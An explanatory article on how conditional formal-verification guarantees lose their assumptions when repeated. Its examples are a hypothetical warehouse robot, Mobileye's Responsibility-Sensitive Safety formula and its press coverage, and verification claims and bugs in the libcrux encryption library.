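# When "Provably Safe" Drops Its Conditions: How Formal Guarantees About AI and Software Are Misread

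## What a conditional guarantee says and how its conditions get lost

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program, a chip design or a machine behaves as its designers specified. A proof covers every case that fits its premises, not just the cases that somebody thought to test. Standards bodies have long favoured the method for critical systems. The Common Criteria, a scheme for evaluating product security, require it at their highest levels of assurance, as Jaeger and Hardin (2009) note in *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems*. More recently, developers have claimed proofs about self-driving cars, encryption software and chatbots, and some researchers hope for proofs about very capable AI.

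Such a proof gives a conditional guarantee, a statement of the form "if assumptions A hold, property G holds". It shows that G follows from A, but not that A is true. Companies, newspapers and ministries often leave out A when they repeat the result, and people then take G alone as a claim that the system is safe.

An invented case makes this easier to follow. A company builds a robot that carries boxes around a warehouse, and its engineers prove the following:

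> If the sensors detect everyone within 5 metres, the floor is dry and nobody runs, then the robot hits a person with probability at most one in a million per shift.

### The parts of the proof

To get this guarantee, the engineers need a specification, a world model and a verifier. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses these terms in a proposal for AI systems in general, but they also apply to the robot.

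The specification is the precise property that the engineers prove, in this case a bound on the probability that the robot hits a person during one shift. That is narrower than what most people mean by "safe". A robot that topples a shelf, drops a box on somebody's foot or blocks a fire exit still meets it. A specification can also be wrong, and the proof can still succeed. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which describes security software that AI agents wrote and a proof tool checked, lists "a correct proof of a wrong specification" as a remaining risk. As a defence, it proposes having a person compare the specification with the published standard.

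The engineers prove the property for a world model, which is a mathematical description of the environment. Suppose the loaded robot travels at 1 metre per second and needs 2 seconds and 1 metre to stop on dry concrete. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 3.2 metres in that time. Together they cover 4.2 metres, so if the robot brakes when it sees somebody 5 metres away, it stops before they meet. The remaining one in a million is the chance, in the model, that the brakes fail. This result depends on each of the model's assumptions. On a wet floor, the robot slides further than 1 metre. A person running at 4 metres per second covers 8 metres in the 2 seconds, and if the cameras miss somebody, the robot never starts to brake.

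Assumptions can also be so strong that nothing satisfies them. Any conclusion can be proved from contradictory assumptions. Jaeger and Hardin give the example of a specification that requires a variable to equal both 0 and 1. Most tools for the B method, a formal method used in industry, will report it as "100% proven". Trying to implement the specification would expose the contradiction, but some certification levels require a formal specification without a formal implementation.

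The verifier is the procedure or program that checks the proof. Proof assistants such as Lean do this with a small core program, the kernel, which re-checks every step, so people have to trust the kernel but not the person or program that wrote the proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 that let a bogus proof of the theorem pass as checked.

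The verification boundary separates what a proof covers from what people trust without one. For software, *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) places it between code with machine-checked proofs and code without them. For the robot, the program that plans routes and decides when to brake may lie inside the boundary, while the cameras, the brakes and the cleaning crew that keeps the floor dry lie outside it.

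Failures tend to occur along that line. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three systems that run across several machines and have machine-checked proofs, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the thin layer of unproved code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in the specifications. A server built with one of the systems, Verdi, crashed because its developers had assumed that one call to the operating system returns a client's whole request, when it sometimes returns only part.

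### What the robot's proof supports on 98% of shifts

Suppose the warehouse's records show that the three assumptions hold together on 98% of shifts. On the other 2% somebody has mopped, or a camera is dirty, or a late worker is running for the door. Let $H$ be the event that the robot hits a person during a shift and $A$ the event that the assumptions hold. By the ordinary rules of probability,

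$$P(H) = P(H \mid A)\,P(A) + P(H \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A).$$

The proof bounds $P(H \mid A)$ at one in a million. It puts no bound at all on $P(H \mid \neg A)$, the chance of a hit when an assumption fails, so the only value that is certainly high enough is 1. That gives

$$P(H) \le P(H \mid A)\,P(A) + P(\neg A) \le 0.000001 \times 0.98 + 0.02 \approx 0.02.$$

The proof and the records together therefore support a bound of about 2% per shift, which is 20,000 times the figure in the guarantee.

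This 2% is an upper limit, not an estimate. The risk would be that high only if the robot hit somebody on every shift with a wet floor or a runner. If it hit somebody on one in a thousand of those shifts, the overall risk would be about 21 in a million. The proof is compatible with both figures, and only data about those shifts could decide between them. A journalist who wrote that the robot has a 2% chance of hitting somebody would misreport the result about as badly as one who wrote "one in a million" without the conditions.

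The ceiling also shows where effort helps most. If the engineers sharpen their proof from one in a million to one in a billion, the ceiling stays at 2%. If the cleaning crew halves the number of bad shifts, the ceiling drops to 1%. A ceiling of ten in a million would require the assumptions to fail on no more than about nine shifts in a million. The ceiling rises over time. Dalrymple and colleagues give a rule for this. If a world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step, a policy that meets its specification in the model should meet it in reality over $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. If $\epsilon$ is 2% and bad shifts occur independently, the lower bound over fifty shifts is 36%, though the robot may do far better.

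Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply the same identity to scientific reports on catastrophes, with $A$ as the event that the report's argument is sound. If a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening given a flaw, the total probability is just over one in a million. Even a report that calls the event impossible establishes only that $P(H \mid A) = 0$. Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a flaw could as easily mean that the true risk is lower than reported, but when the reported figure is already close to zero, nearly every other value lies above it.

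In an extreme example, described in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist spoke of odds below $10^{-40}$ that CERN's Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. The upper limit on the total risk depends mostly on the chance that the safety assessment contains an error, which is far higher than $10^{-40}$.

### Four kinds of loss

A report can misstate the robot's guarantee in four ways. Each wrong version in the table changes only one element.

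| Kind of loss | What the report does | The robot's guarantee, wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped assumption | States the conclusion and leaves out a condition on which it depends | "The robot hits a person with probability at most one in a million per shift." |
| Widened scope | Presents a proof about one component as a proof about the whole system | "If the sensors see everyone within 5 metres, the floor is dry and nobody runs, the warehouse's vehicles, forklifts included, hit a person with probability at most one in a million per shift." |
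| Swapped property | Replaces the specification with "safe", "secure" or "correct" | "If the sensors see everyone within 5 metres, the floor is dry and nobody runs, the probability that the robot is unsafe is at most one in a million per shift." |
| Dropped probability | Turns a bound on a probability into a certainty | "If the sensors see everyone within 5 metres, the floor is dry and nobody runs, the robot never hits a person." |

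In practice the losses come in combination, and "warehouse automation mathematically proven safe" contains all four.

A mild real example appears on a slide from Lean (2026), the project behind the proof assistant. According to the slide, an AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and "proved the code correct". The theorem printed underneath shows only that compressing some data and then decompressing it returns the original data, provided that the data is no larger than a set output limit. The phrase "proved the code correct" leaves out the size limit and suggests much more than the theorem establishes. A "compressor" and "decompressor" that both copied their input unchanged would also satisfy the theorem. To the project's credit, the slide includes the theorem, so anyone who reads Lean can see what was proved.

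"Secure" is another word that often implies more than was proved. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports proofs that encryption code computes what the standard prescribes and never halts with an error. The programmers also wrote the code so that its running time should not reveal secret keys, but they did not prove that the code keeps the keys from leaking. An accurate summary therefore cannot list that protection as proved.

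A claim can state all its conditions, though this makes it long. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes what a method called OSS-Verify proves about a software library. For every input smaller than 64 MB, and under every operating-system response and memory layout in the model, the program ends normally, with no memory errors and no failed internal checks. The proof covers only the calls that one test program makes to the library. Nearly every phrase in that account is a condition, so an editor who shortened it would almost certainly cause one of the four losses.

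### Overclaims and misreadings

The fault may lie with the speaker or the audience. If the robot's brochure reads "mathematically proven never to hit a person", the company has overclaimed, and even a careful reader can't recover the three assumptions from it. If the brochure prints the full guarantee and a warehouse manager then assures the insurer that the robot cannot hit anybody, the manager has misread it. The speaker can fix an overclaim by correcting the statement, but a misread statement was already accurate, so the remedy, if there is one, is to change how and where the speaker presents the conditions.

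In many intermediate cases, the conditions are in the document but far from the claim. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) describes a real system similar to the warehouse robot. Its controller slows a robot arm whenever it might touch somebody, so that the energy of the contact stays below thresholds for pain and injury. The abstract claims "formal safety guarantees", and the introduction extends them to "arbitrary human motion". The assumptions appear a few pages later. They are that the system can measure the person's pose with bounded error and delay, that no part of the body approaches the robot faster than 1.6 metres per second (a figure from an industrial standard), and that the person does not actively move into a hurtful contact. Further on, the paper adds that somebody has to inform the system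 if an unusually large person works next to it.

In the paper, "arbitrary" evidently means any movement up to that speed, which a jogger exceeds. Whether the abstract overclaims depends on who is expected to read it. A roboticist would expect a list of assumptions and look for it, but a warehouse manager who reads only the abstract has no reason to suspect that the list exists.

A result reaches different readers as it is passed along. It usually goes from the paper to its abstract, then to a press release or product page, a news report and finally a policy text. For the robot, the paper gives all three assumptions in its section on the model. The abstract keeps the one-in-a-million figure. The press release calls the robot "provably safe", the newspaper reports that it cannot hurt anyone, and an official guideline recommends that employers buy "provably safe" machines. The journalist and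 the official may each have reported their source faithfully. An early overclaim can still reach the policy text because each later writer works from the text just before.

Developers feel the temptation to state a guarantee without its conditions. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) writes that he has learned to "resist the temptation of simplifying things too much" for the sake of a larger audience. He adds that a proof about source code is not an unconditional proof about the program people run, because compilers and system libraries come in between.

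### What the proof is good for

The robot's proof is still useful. If A implies G, then a failure of G means that something in A has failed, or that the verifier has. If the robot starts hitting people once a week, investigators can check the cameras, the floor and the runners first and the braking logic last. As long as the assumptions hold, the proof rules out a whole class of failures for every possible encounter in the warehouse, which no amount of testing could do.

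The record of verified software supports this, at least on a small scale. Fonseca and colleagues studied their three systems for more than eight months and looked specifically for errors in the verified protocols, the rules that keep data consistent across machines. They found none, whereas mature systems without proofs had many. They caution that three research prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample to generalise from. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports a similar pattern for CompCert, a program that translates C code for the processor. CompCert has had far fewer bugs than ordinary compilers, and the ones people found were in the specification and in the parts that its developers trust without proof.

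In a more recent example, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes testing a verified version of zlib with malformed inputs. According to the results quoted by jmason.ie (2026), 105 million runs found no memory errors in the application code and two bugs outside the boundary of the proofs. One was a buffer overflow (a write past the end of a block of memory) in the Lean runtime, the support code the program runs on. The title is fair about the runtime but could wrongly suggest that the proof failed.

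The list of assumptions is useful because engineers can work through it. According to *Using Proof Dependencies to Manage Verification Projects* (2026), they can eliminate an assumption about unverified code by verifying the code. If they do not intend to verify it, they can review the assumption and test it while the program runs. They can use another proof tool to prove a hard mathematical fact. *Igloo* (2020) gives the attacker model, the description of what an adversary can do, as an assumption that no formal proof can remove. In *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out that nobody can settle assumptions about an environment before knowing which environment it will be, and propose monitoring those assumptions after deployment.

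Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, show how such monitoring can work. They verify a system under explicit assumptions, build a monitor for each assumption to estimate the probability that it holds, and combine the results into one estimate of whether the guarantee applies at that moment. If the robot's monitors put the three conditions at 99%, 98% and 97%, and the conditions are independent, the combined estimate is their product, about 94%. Below some threshold, the robot can switch to a backup controller or call a human. In trials on a mountain car (a standard toy problem in control) and an underwater vehicle, the combined monitors predicted safety violations better than the individual monitors. The method needs assumptions whose failure tends to lead to harm. If the robot would stop in time on a damp floor anyway,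 a monitor that raises an alarm at every damp patch is a poor predictor of safety violations.

Suppose the warehouse's monitors catch 95% of the bad shifts in time and park the robot, and that a parked robot hits nobody. The assumptions then fail unnoticed on one shift in a thousand, so the ceiling falls from 2% to about 0.1%. That is still a thousand times the figure in the guarantee, but the company could defend it in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

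## Mobileye's safety formula for self-driving cars

Like the warehouse robot, a self-driving car must be able to stop in time, but at motorway speed. Whether it can depends on its brakes, the road and what other people do. In 2017 Mobileye, an Intel-owned maker of driver-assistance cameras, proposed a set of safety rules for self-driving cars called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, offered Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) as an alternative to demonstrating safety through miles driven. They put the chance of a fatal accident at one in a million per hour of human driving and assumed the public would want machines to be a thousand times safer. Test cars would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show that, and start again after every change to the planning software.

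Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) expresses five common-sense rules mathematically. A car should not hit someone from behind, cut in recklessly, or insist on its right of way. It should be careful where visibility is limited, and it should avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. Mobileye describes the rules as an interpretation of the "duty of care", the legal principle that people must take reasonable care not to harm others.

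### The following distance

The rule about hitting someone from behind has the simplest mathematics. In the worst case, the car in front brakes as hard as it can, and the car behind speeds up for a moment before it reacts. To avoid a crash, the car behind needs a gap of at least

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right\}.$$

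Here $v_r$ is the speed of the rear car and $v_f$ the speed of the front car. The response time $\rho$ is how long the rear car takes to start braking, and $a$ is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least $b_{\min}$, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most $b_{\max}$. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last term is the front car's stopping distance.

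Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with $\rho$ = 0.5 s, $a$ = 3 m/s², $b_{\min}$ = 4 m/s² and $b_{\max}$ = 8 m/s². The rear car covers about 15 metres while it reacts and 124 metres while it brakes. The front car needs 56 metres to stop. The required gap is therefore about 83 metres.

The table changes one assumption at a time. The last column gives the speed at which the rear car would hit the front car if it started 83 metres behind.

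| What differs from the assumptions | Gap needed | Impact speed with an 83-metre gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83 m | No impact |
| The front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 94 m | 34 km/h |
| The response time is 1 s | 111 m | 54 km/h |
| The front car stops dead | 139 m | 76 km/h |
| The rear car's brakes deliver only 2 m/s² | 207 m | 80 km/h |

The algebra is right in every row. The crashes happen because somebody put a wrong number into the formula.

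Engineers could choose very cautious numbers. If they assumed that any car ahead could stop instantly, their own car would always have to stay at least 139 metres behind it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that extreme because traffic could not flow normally, and they want regulators to set reasonable values.

### What the proof establishes

When the gap shrinks to the minimum, the situation is "dangerous" under RSS and the rear car must make a "proper response". For $\rho$ seconds it may accelerate by no more than $a$, and then it must brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Each dangerous period begins with a gap just large enough for a proper response to prevent a crash, so the proof extends by induction from one period to the next over the whole journey. The proof assumes that the front car never rolls backwards or brakes harder than $b_{\max}$.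 If the front car does brake harder, in the paper's words, "the inductive proof breaks and there might be an accident".

They then add rules for sideways movement and prove a broader theorem: on a road with several parallel lanes, no collisions occur if all cars respond properly at all times. They call this accident-free world "utopia" and make clear that no single car can bring it about. Their example is a car boxed in on a highway, which can do nothing if a neighbouring car swerves into it.

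The paper also claims that a car that follows the rules will not cause an accident. The theorem implies that if two cars collide, at least one of them did not respond properly, and RSS defines that car as responsible. A car that did respond properly is therefore never responsible, however recklessly other people drive. The proof cannot settle whether this is a good definition of responsibility, which is a question about law and custom.

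"No crash" and "not to blame" are thus different specifications that need different assumptions. Everybody has to follow the rules to guarantee "no crash", but only the car itself has to follow them to guarantee "not to blame", though it still needs brakes that deliver $b_{\min}$. The passengers in the boxed-in car get hurt even if their car is blameless.

The formal guarantee covers only the car's decisions. It assumes that the hardware and software work without error, and it leaves the sensors to a separate, statistical argument. That argument holds that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to check the sensors against the target of one death in a billion hours, because at least two independent systems look for each object. Two systems that each fail in one hour out of 30,000 would both fail in about one hour out of a billion, but only if their failures are independent,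 which they are not when the same fog blinds both.

Later researchers have checked part of this by machine. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof that RSS avoids collisions, built in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. The proof covers only movement along the lane. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the RSS rules were originally written as equations of motion rather than in formal logic, which makes it hard to derive what they imply. It also gives a good short summary of RSS that includes the main condition, saying the rules would lead to zero accidents "if followed by all cars in traffic".

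### From the paper to the headlines

Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive and one of the paper's authors, presented RSS in Seoul on 17 October 2017. Intel headed its press release "Intel and Mobileye Offer Formula to Prove Safety of Autonomous Vehicles". The headline refers to safety, but the proof for a single car concerns blame. It also extends the claim from the car's decisions to the whole vehicle. Intel was more exact in the opening paragraph, where it promised a car that "does not cause accidents for which it can be blamed".

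Further down, Intel describes a "Safe State" in which the car "cannot be the cause of an accident", whatever other vehicles do. That claim is defensible under the paper's definition of responsibility, but most readers who don't have the definition will take "cause" in its everyday sense. The release also drops assumptions, since it gives no figure for the "lightning-fast reaction times" it mentions and omits braking rates. Shashua was more careful in his talk. He said that self-driving cars cannot avoid accidents due to actions beyond their control, and that even the most responsible driver is only "very unlikely" to cause one. Intel's description of the Safe State drops that probability and uses "cannot" instead.

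The news reports drew on the same material but vary in how they present the claim. Engadget's *Intel proposes a mathematical formula for self-driving car safety* (2017) puts the word "prove" in quotation marks, but also describes a state with "no risk" that the car will cause an accident. The Drive's *Intel Wants to Use Math to Prove Self-Driving Cars Are Safe* at least presents the proof as an ambition. Electronic Design's *Formula Accounts for Fault in Self-Driving Vehicle Accidents* closely follows Intel's opening sentence but says that the car "does not cause accidents", leaving off the last few words, which limited the claim to accidents for which the car could be blamed.

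FutureFive New Zealand's *Intel proves that autonomous vehicles are safe* (2017) misstates Intel's claim the most. Intel had offered a formula that might be used in a proof, but the headline reports a finished proof about autonomous vehicles in general. It also drops every assumption and changes the property being proved. The article is nearly word for word Intel's release and includes Shashua's remark about accidents that self-driving cars cannot avoid, so anyone who read to the end could have corrected the headline.

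### Blame and crashes

Some critics thought Mobileye emphasized fault to protect manufacturers from lawsuits. Shashua (2017), in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, called this a misunderstanding and wrote that human judgment includes "avoiding accidents and not merely avoiding blame". He gave the example of a car that has a green light but is blocked by someone who ran a red light. Under RSS, the car may not drive into the other vehicle and would be at fault if it did. The car may also cross a solid line to avoid a collision, as long as it does not cause a separate one.

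These rules require more than obeying traffic law, but the evidence Shashua offers is about blame. He reports that his team went through 37 scenarios from a US government study, covering 99.4% of its 6 million crashes, and found none where someone was to blame under RSS but not by common sense. This supports RSS's definition of responsibility but doesn't show how many of those crashes a car running RSS would have avoided. Shashua also estimates that properly engineered cars could cause a thousand times fewer collisions than human drivers, though he presents this as a belief.

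The company also used "prove" in an empirical sense. Intel's *If You Can Drive in Jerusalem, You Can Drive (Almost) Anywhere* (2018) announced road tests meant, among other things, "to prove" that RSS increases safety. Road tests are a reasonable way to find that out, but they give the kind of statistical evidence that the 2017 paper had called inadequate. Someone who read both announcements could easily think the company had already proved mathematically that RSS increases safety.

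### What the formula takes for granted about roads and brakes

Shashua wrote in the same article that machines "always know their reaction time and braking power". Two years later, *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) explained why a car often cannot know its braking power. Weast worked at Intel, which paid for the research as part of a joint project to validate and improve RSS. The critics therefore had an interest in RSS succeeding, and they confirmed its formula for common situations.

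They object to the numbers that go into the formula. Brakes weaken when they overheat or get splashed by a puddle, and tyres wear down. On a bend, the tyres use some of their grip to turn the car, which leaves less for braking. On a downhill slope, gravity works against the brakes. The front car may also brake harder than $b_{\max}$ because its owner has fitted better brakes or tyres. Average road conditions are of little help because braking depends on the patch of road under each wheel. In snow, the front car may brake on a cleared track while the car behind, slightly to one side, brakes on ice.

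Koopman and colleagues also list events that break the assumptions outright. A boulder may fall onto the road and stop the front car instantly, or a lorry may spill its load, as in a real case they cite involving slime eels. The front car may swerve out of the lane and reveal a much slower one just ahead. It may also slide backwards down an icy hill, though other parts of RSS generally cover sliding backwards. They warn that road conditions can be dangerous even when every vehicle follows the RSS rules. The claim "If everybody follows the rules, nobody crashes" therefore still needs a condition about the physical world.

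They calculated the gap for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h) under many combinations of braking ability. About 40 metres is enough when both cars can brake hard, but the gap grows to 727 metres when the rear car is on ice and the front car has excellent grip. A car that always kept that gap would be safe from this danger, but most people would not want to own it or drive behind it.

Koopman and colleagues also report a gap in the formula itself and add a correction for it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues compare where the two cars come to rest, which works if the front car has the better brakes. Their proof assumes this in passing, but their statement of the result doesn't mention it. If both cars travel at 30 m/s, and the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² while the front car brakes at no more than 4 m/s², the rear car's stopping distance is so much shorter that the formula gives a minimum gap of zero.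 But during the half-second response time, the rear car is still speeding up while the front car slows down, so it needs a gap of about 2.4 metres to avoid a collision. The error is small, but it shows that a theorem can omit a condition its proof relies on, before any journalist is involved.

As a remedy, Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many narrow classes, such as flat dry road or steep icy road. Engineers would prove a safe distance for each class, using the worst values possible within it. The car would then estimate which class it is in and switch when conditions change, for instance when it nears a bridge in freezing weather. The proof holds as long as the car has picked the right class, so all the uncertainty is in that choice. In the warehouse example, this is like keeping the proof's bound on $P(H \mid A)$ and working on $P(A)$ separately. They leave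 the mathematics of the switching to future work.

### A standard for the assumptions

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had asked regulators to set the parameters, and Koopman and colleagues recommended more work with governments and standards bodies. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international engineering association, took up this work in IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard on assumptions in safety models for automated driving. For a range of common traffic situations, the standard sets out the minimum assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users that developers of such a model have to consider. When one car follows another, for example, they have to consider how hard the car in front might brake.

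The standard does not require RSS and leaves the numerical values open. It therefore doesn't decide whether 8 m/s² is a sensible limit for the car in front, but a developer who follows it has to consider the question. This makes a dropped assumption easier to spot, because an inspector can compare the developer's claim with the standard's list. However, the list is about other road users, and much of what worried Koopman and colleagues was the state of the car's own brakes and of the road.

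In August 2026, Mobileye's page *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) still described IEEE 2846 as "forthcoming". It also reports that a Chinese industry alliance had approved a standard based on RSS, with definitions of minimum safe distance, dangerous situation and proper response.

### Mobileye's later claims

The company's wording has become more cautious. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) requires a self-driving system to go at least as long between failures as human drivers do and to eliminate "unreasonable risk", with the provider open about where it draws that line. The first requirement is statistical, an approach the 2017 paper had called naive as a basis for guaranteeing safety. In July 2025 Mobileye presented RSS as a model that could help industry and government agree on what safe driving means, a much smaller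 claim than having a formula to prove safety.

A headline can still omit conditions that appear in its text, even when no proof is involved. Mobileye (2026) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, "Certifies Mobileye's AV Safety Approach" for cars that drive themselves without human help under set conditions. According to the text below the headline, TÜV SÜD "formally recommended" the company's safety management system, which is how Mobileye organises its safety work. A recommendation is weaker than a certificate. S&P Global's headline, *TÜV SÜD issues formal recommendation for Mobileye safety management system*, includes both limits.

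By contrast, Elektrobit (2026), a software supplier, describes Mobileye's self-driving system as working without human intervention "in a defined area and under certain driving conditions". This sentence includes the condition with the claim, but a passenger would still want to know which driving conditions it means. The answer will soon matter in practice, because CNA's *Self-driving tech supplier Mobileye plans US robotaxi service next year* (2026) reports that Mobileye intends to put about 100 robotaxis on the streets of a large American city from 2027.

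### "Modulo assumptions"

Even people who know the subject can misstate what RSS guarantees. David Manheim's *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* defends formal proofs for AI in the physical world, using RSS as its main example. Manheim proposes to build a car on a verified operating-system core, estimate the failure rates of its sensors with ordinary engineering methods, and have a simple, proven program block any command from the driving AI that would break the RSS rules. He says plainly that such proofs depend on a model of the world, but his original text also claimed that if other cars follow the law, or all cars follow the rules, they "will only have accidents if their sensors are incorrect".

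A commenter whom Manheim calls Oliver replied that nobody had proved any such thing, since the road might be slippery or the car might misread the road's layout. He also wrote that RSS does not mention pedestrians, and Manheim correctly pointed out that it does. Oliver then argued that the paper in effect assumes pedestrians follow the rules too, and that real pedestrians do not. Manheim answered that his claim had been about responsibility all along, and that no car can avoid every person who leaps out in front of it.

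Manheim accepted that his sentence was wrong and changed "have" to "cause". He also added the conditions that no pedestrian jumps into the road away from a crossing, nobody does anything else illegal, and no meteor or lightning strikes, and he noted that some low probability of an accident remains. These edits correct the property being claimed, restore several missing assumptions and the missing probability, and more than double the length of the sentence. The new version still doesn't mention icy roads. Manheim thinks ordinary reliability engineering already deals with slippery roads, but someone who reads only the sentence can't know that.

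The words in square brackets in the title came from another exchange. Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, commented that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because a car's perception would have to recognise everything it does not know. Manheim agreed in general but thought this did not affect his narrower goal of cars that do not cause accidents. Dietterich then suggested that the field of "provable safety" should call itself "provable safety modulo assumptions", where "modulo" is mathematicians' shorthand for "apart from". Researchers would state their assumptions explicitly and measure progress by how far they could reduce them. A sensor that reliably detects ice would then count as progress, even though it would not change any theorem.

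Manheim liked Dietterich's proposal to rename the field and applied it to the title of his own essay, crediting Dietterich in a note. Another commenter agreed with the proposal but said the new name was not very short or catchy, and suggested "guarantee" instead, because shops also give guarantees and people don't mistake those for proofs.

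## The libcrux encryption library and the label "formally verified"

Encryption software depends less on the physical world than a car, whose safety proof can fail because of ice or worn brakes. The software turns numbers into other numbers according to a published standard, so a proof can cover most of what matters about the calculation. Chrome, Firefox and the Linux kernel already run encryption code that comes with such proofs, as Bhargavan, Franceschino and colleagues (2024) note in *Verifying Libcrux's ML-KEM*.

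Libcrux is a library of encryption code written in Rust. Programmers build it into their software so they don't have to write encryption themselves. It includes ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, a method for digital signatures, both designed to withstand quantum computers. The company behind it was Cryspen, which also makes a related library called hpke-rs. In June 2026, Cryspen moved its cryptographic engineering into a new company, CE Labs (*Announcing CE Labs*, 2026). Its main critic now uses the name "CE Labs" even when writing about events before the split.

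Cryspen wrote on its product page, *The Formally Verified Crypto Library*, that libcrux "has been formally verified" and that this gave readers "the highest level of assurance" that the library was "safe to use and free of bugs". It recommended libcrux for banks, hospitals, cars and governments. The page presents proofs about part of the library as if they covered all of it, describes the code as "safe" and "free of bugs" instead of saying that it meets a specification, and states no assumptions.

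Cryspen was more careful when it wrote for programmers. In the notes to *libcrux 0.0.3*, it claimed proofs for "most of the code" and referred readers to the status of each component. An older introduction to the code was still titled "the formally verified crypto library", but it also had badges for components that Cryspen had mostly not verified yet. A programmer could therefore find limits that a hospital manager would not learn about from the product page.

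### How Cryspen makes its proofs

Cryspen's tool hax translates Rust code into F*, a language for writing programs together with statements about them. Proof engineers add the statements, and F* checks them using an automatic solver. The engineers first prove that the program never "panics", meaning that it never halts on an error such as a number becoming too large for its storage. They then prove that it computes what a mathematical specification prescribes.

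Bhargavan and colleagues give an example from ML-KEM, which often needs the remainder after dividing a number by 3329. Ordinary division can take longer for some numbers than for others, so an attacker who times it might learn something about a secret number. The program therefore multiplies the number by 20,159, adds $2^{25}$ and divides by $2^{26}$, which a processor can do by shifting bits. For 10,000 this gives about 3.5, which the program rounds down to 3. It then subtracts 3 × 3329 from 10,000 to get the correct remainder, 13.

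They proved the following about this piece of code:

> If the input lies between $-2^{26}$ and $2^{26}$, the result lies between −3328 and 3328 and has the same remainder as the input on division by 3329.

Any verified function that calls this one must come with a proof that its input is in range, but an unverified function can pass in any number. The proof also relies on hand-written F* libraries that describe how Rust's arithmetic works. Bhargavan and colleagues call these libraries trusted and say they need careful auditing.

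Formal verification finds real mistakes. While analysing their own code, the libcrux developers discovered that its running time could leak secrets, and this led them to find the same kind of bug in other people's versions of ML-KEM. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* describes a failed attempt to prove a Rust version of SHA-3 correct. SHA-3 condenses data into a short fingerprint, and the proof failed because the code wrote some bytes to the wrong place. The error appeared only when another program collected the output in several parts, as ML-KEM and ML-DSA do.

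### Nine vulnerabilities in unverified code

In *Verification Theatre*, Nadim Kobeissi describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, nine in unverified code and four in the specifications and proofs. Kobeissi is a cryptographer at Symbolic Software, which sells security audits of encryption software and in May 2026 released hpke-ng, a direct competitor to hpke-rs. He therefore stands to gain if Cryspen's customers lose confidence in the company. However, he gives the file and line of most errors, so other programmers can check his claims, and Cryspen has fixed several of the bugs.

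One of the nine caused messages to fail to decrypt in the messaging app Signal. It affected the app's post-quantum ratchet, which keeps replacing the encryption keys during a conversation. Computers split large numbers into bytes and can store the bytes in either order. For example, the bytes 1 and 2 mean 258 in one order and 513 in the other. The library has separate versions of the same algorithm for different processors, and these versions handled byte order differently. A proof about the arithmetic in one version could not have revealed the difference.

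Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) describes another bug, which the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported in November 2025. The library produced different public keys from the same starting value on an Apple computer and a Linux server. The bug was in substitute code for processors that lack a certain instruction. Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief scientist, later wrote that he had introduced the bug and that his test machines never ran that code.

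A third bug was in hpke-rs. Every message in an encrypted session needs a fresh number, called a nonce, and if two messages share one, an attacker may be able to read or forge messages. The library counted messages with a 32-bit counter, which returns to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. Test builds would have halted at that point, but the builds people use would have continued and repeated nonces.

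Kobeissi calls this bug critical, while Cryspen rated it medium. At a thousand messages a second, the counter would take about 50 days to run out. Two people chatting would never send enough messages to exhaust it, but a busy server that kept one session open for weeks could.

A customer who knew how much of the code had no checked proof would be less surprised by the nine bugs. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw* reports, citing Kobeissi's paper, that only 58.4% of the deployed ML-KEM code has checked proofs. The share is zero for the version written for ARM64 processors, which most smartphones use.

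### Four errors in the specifications and proofs

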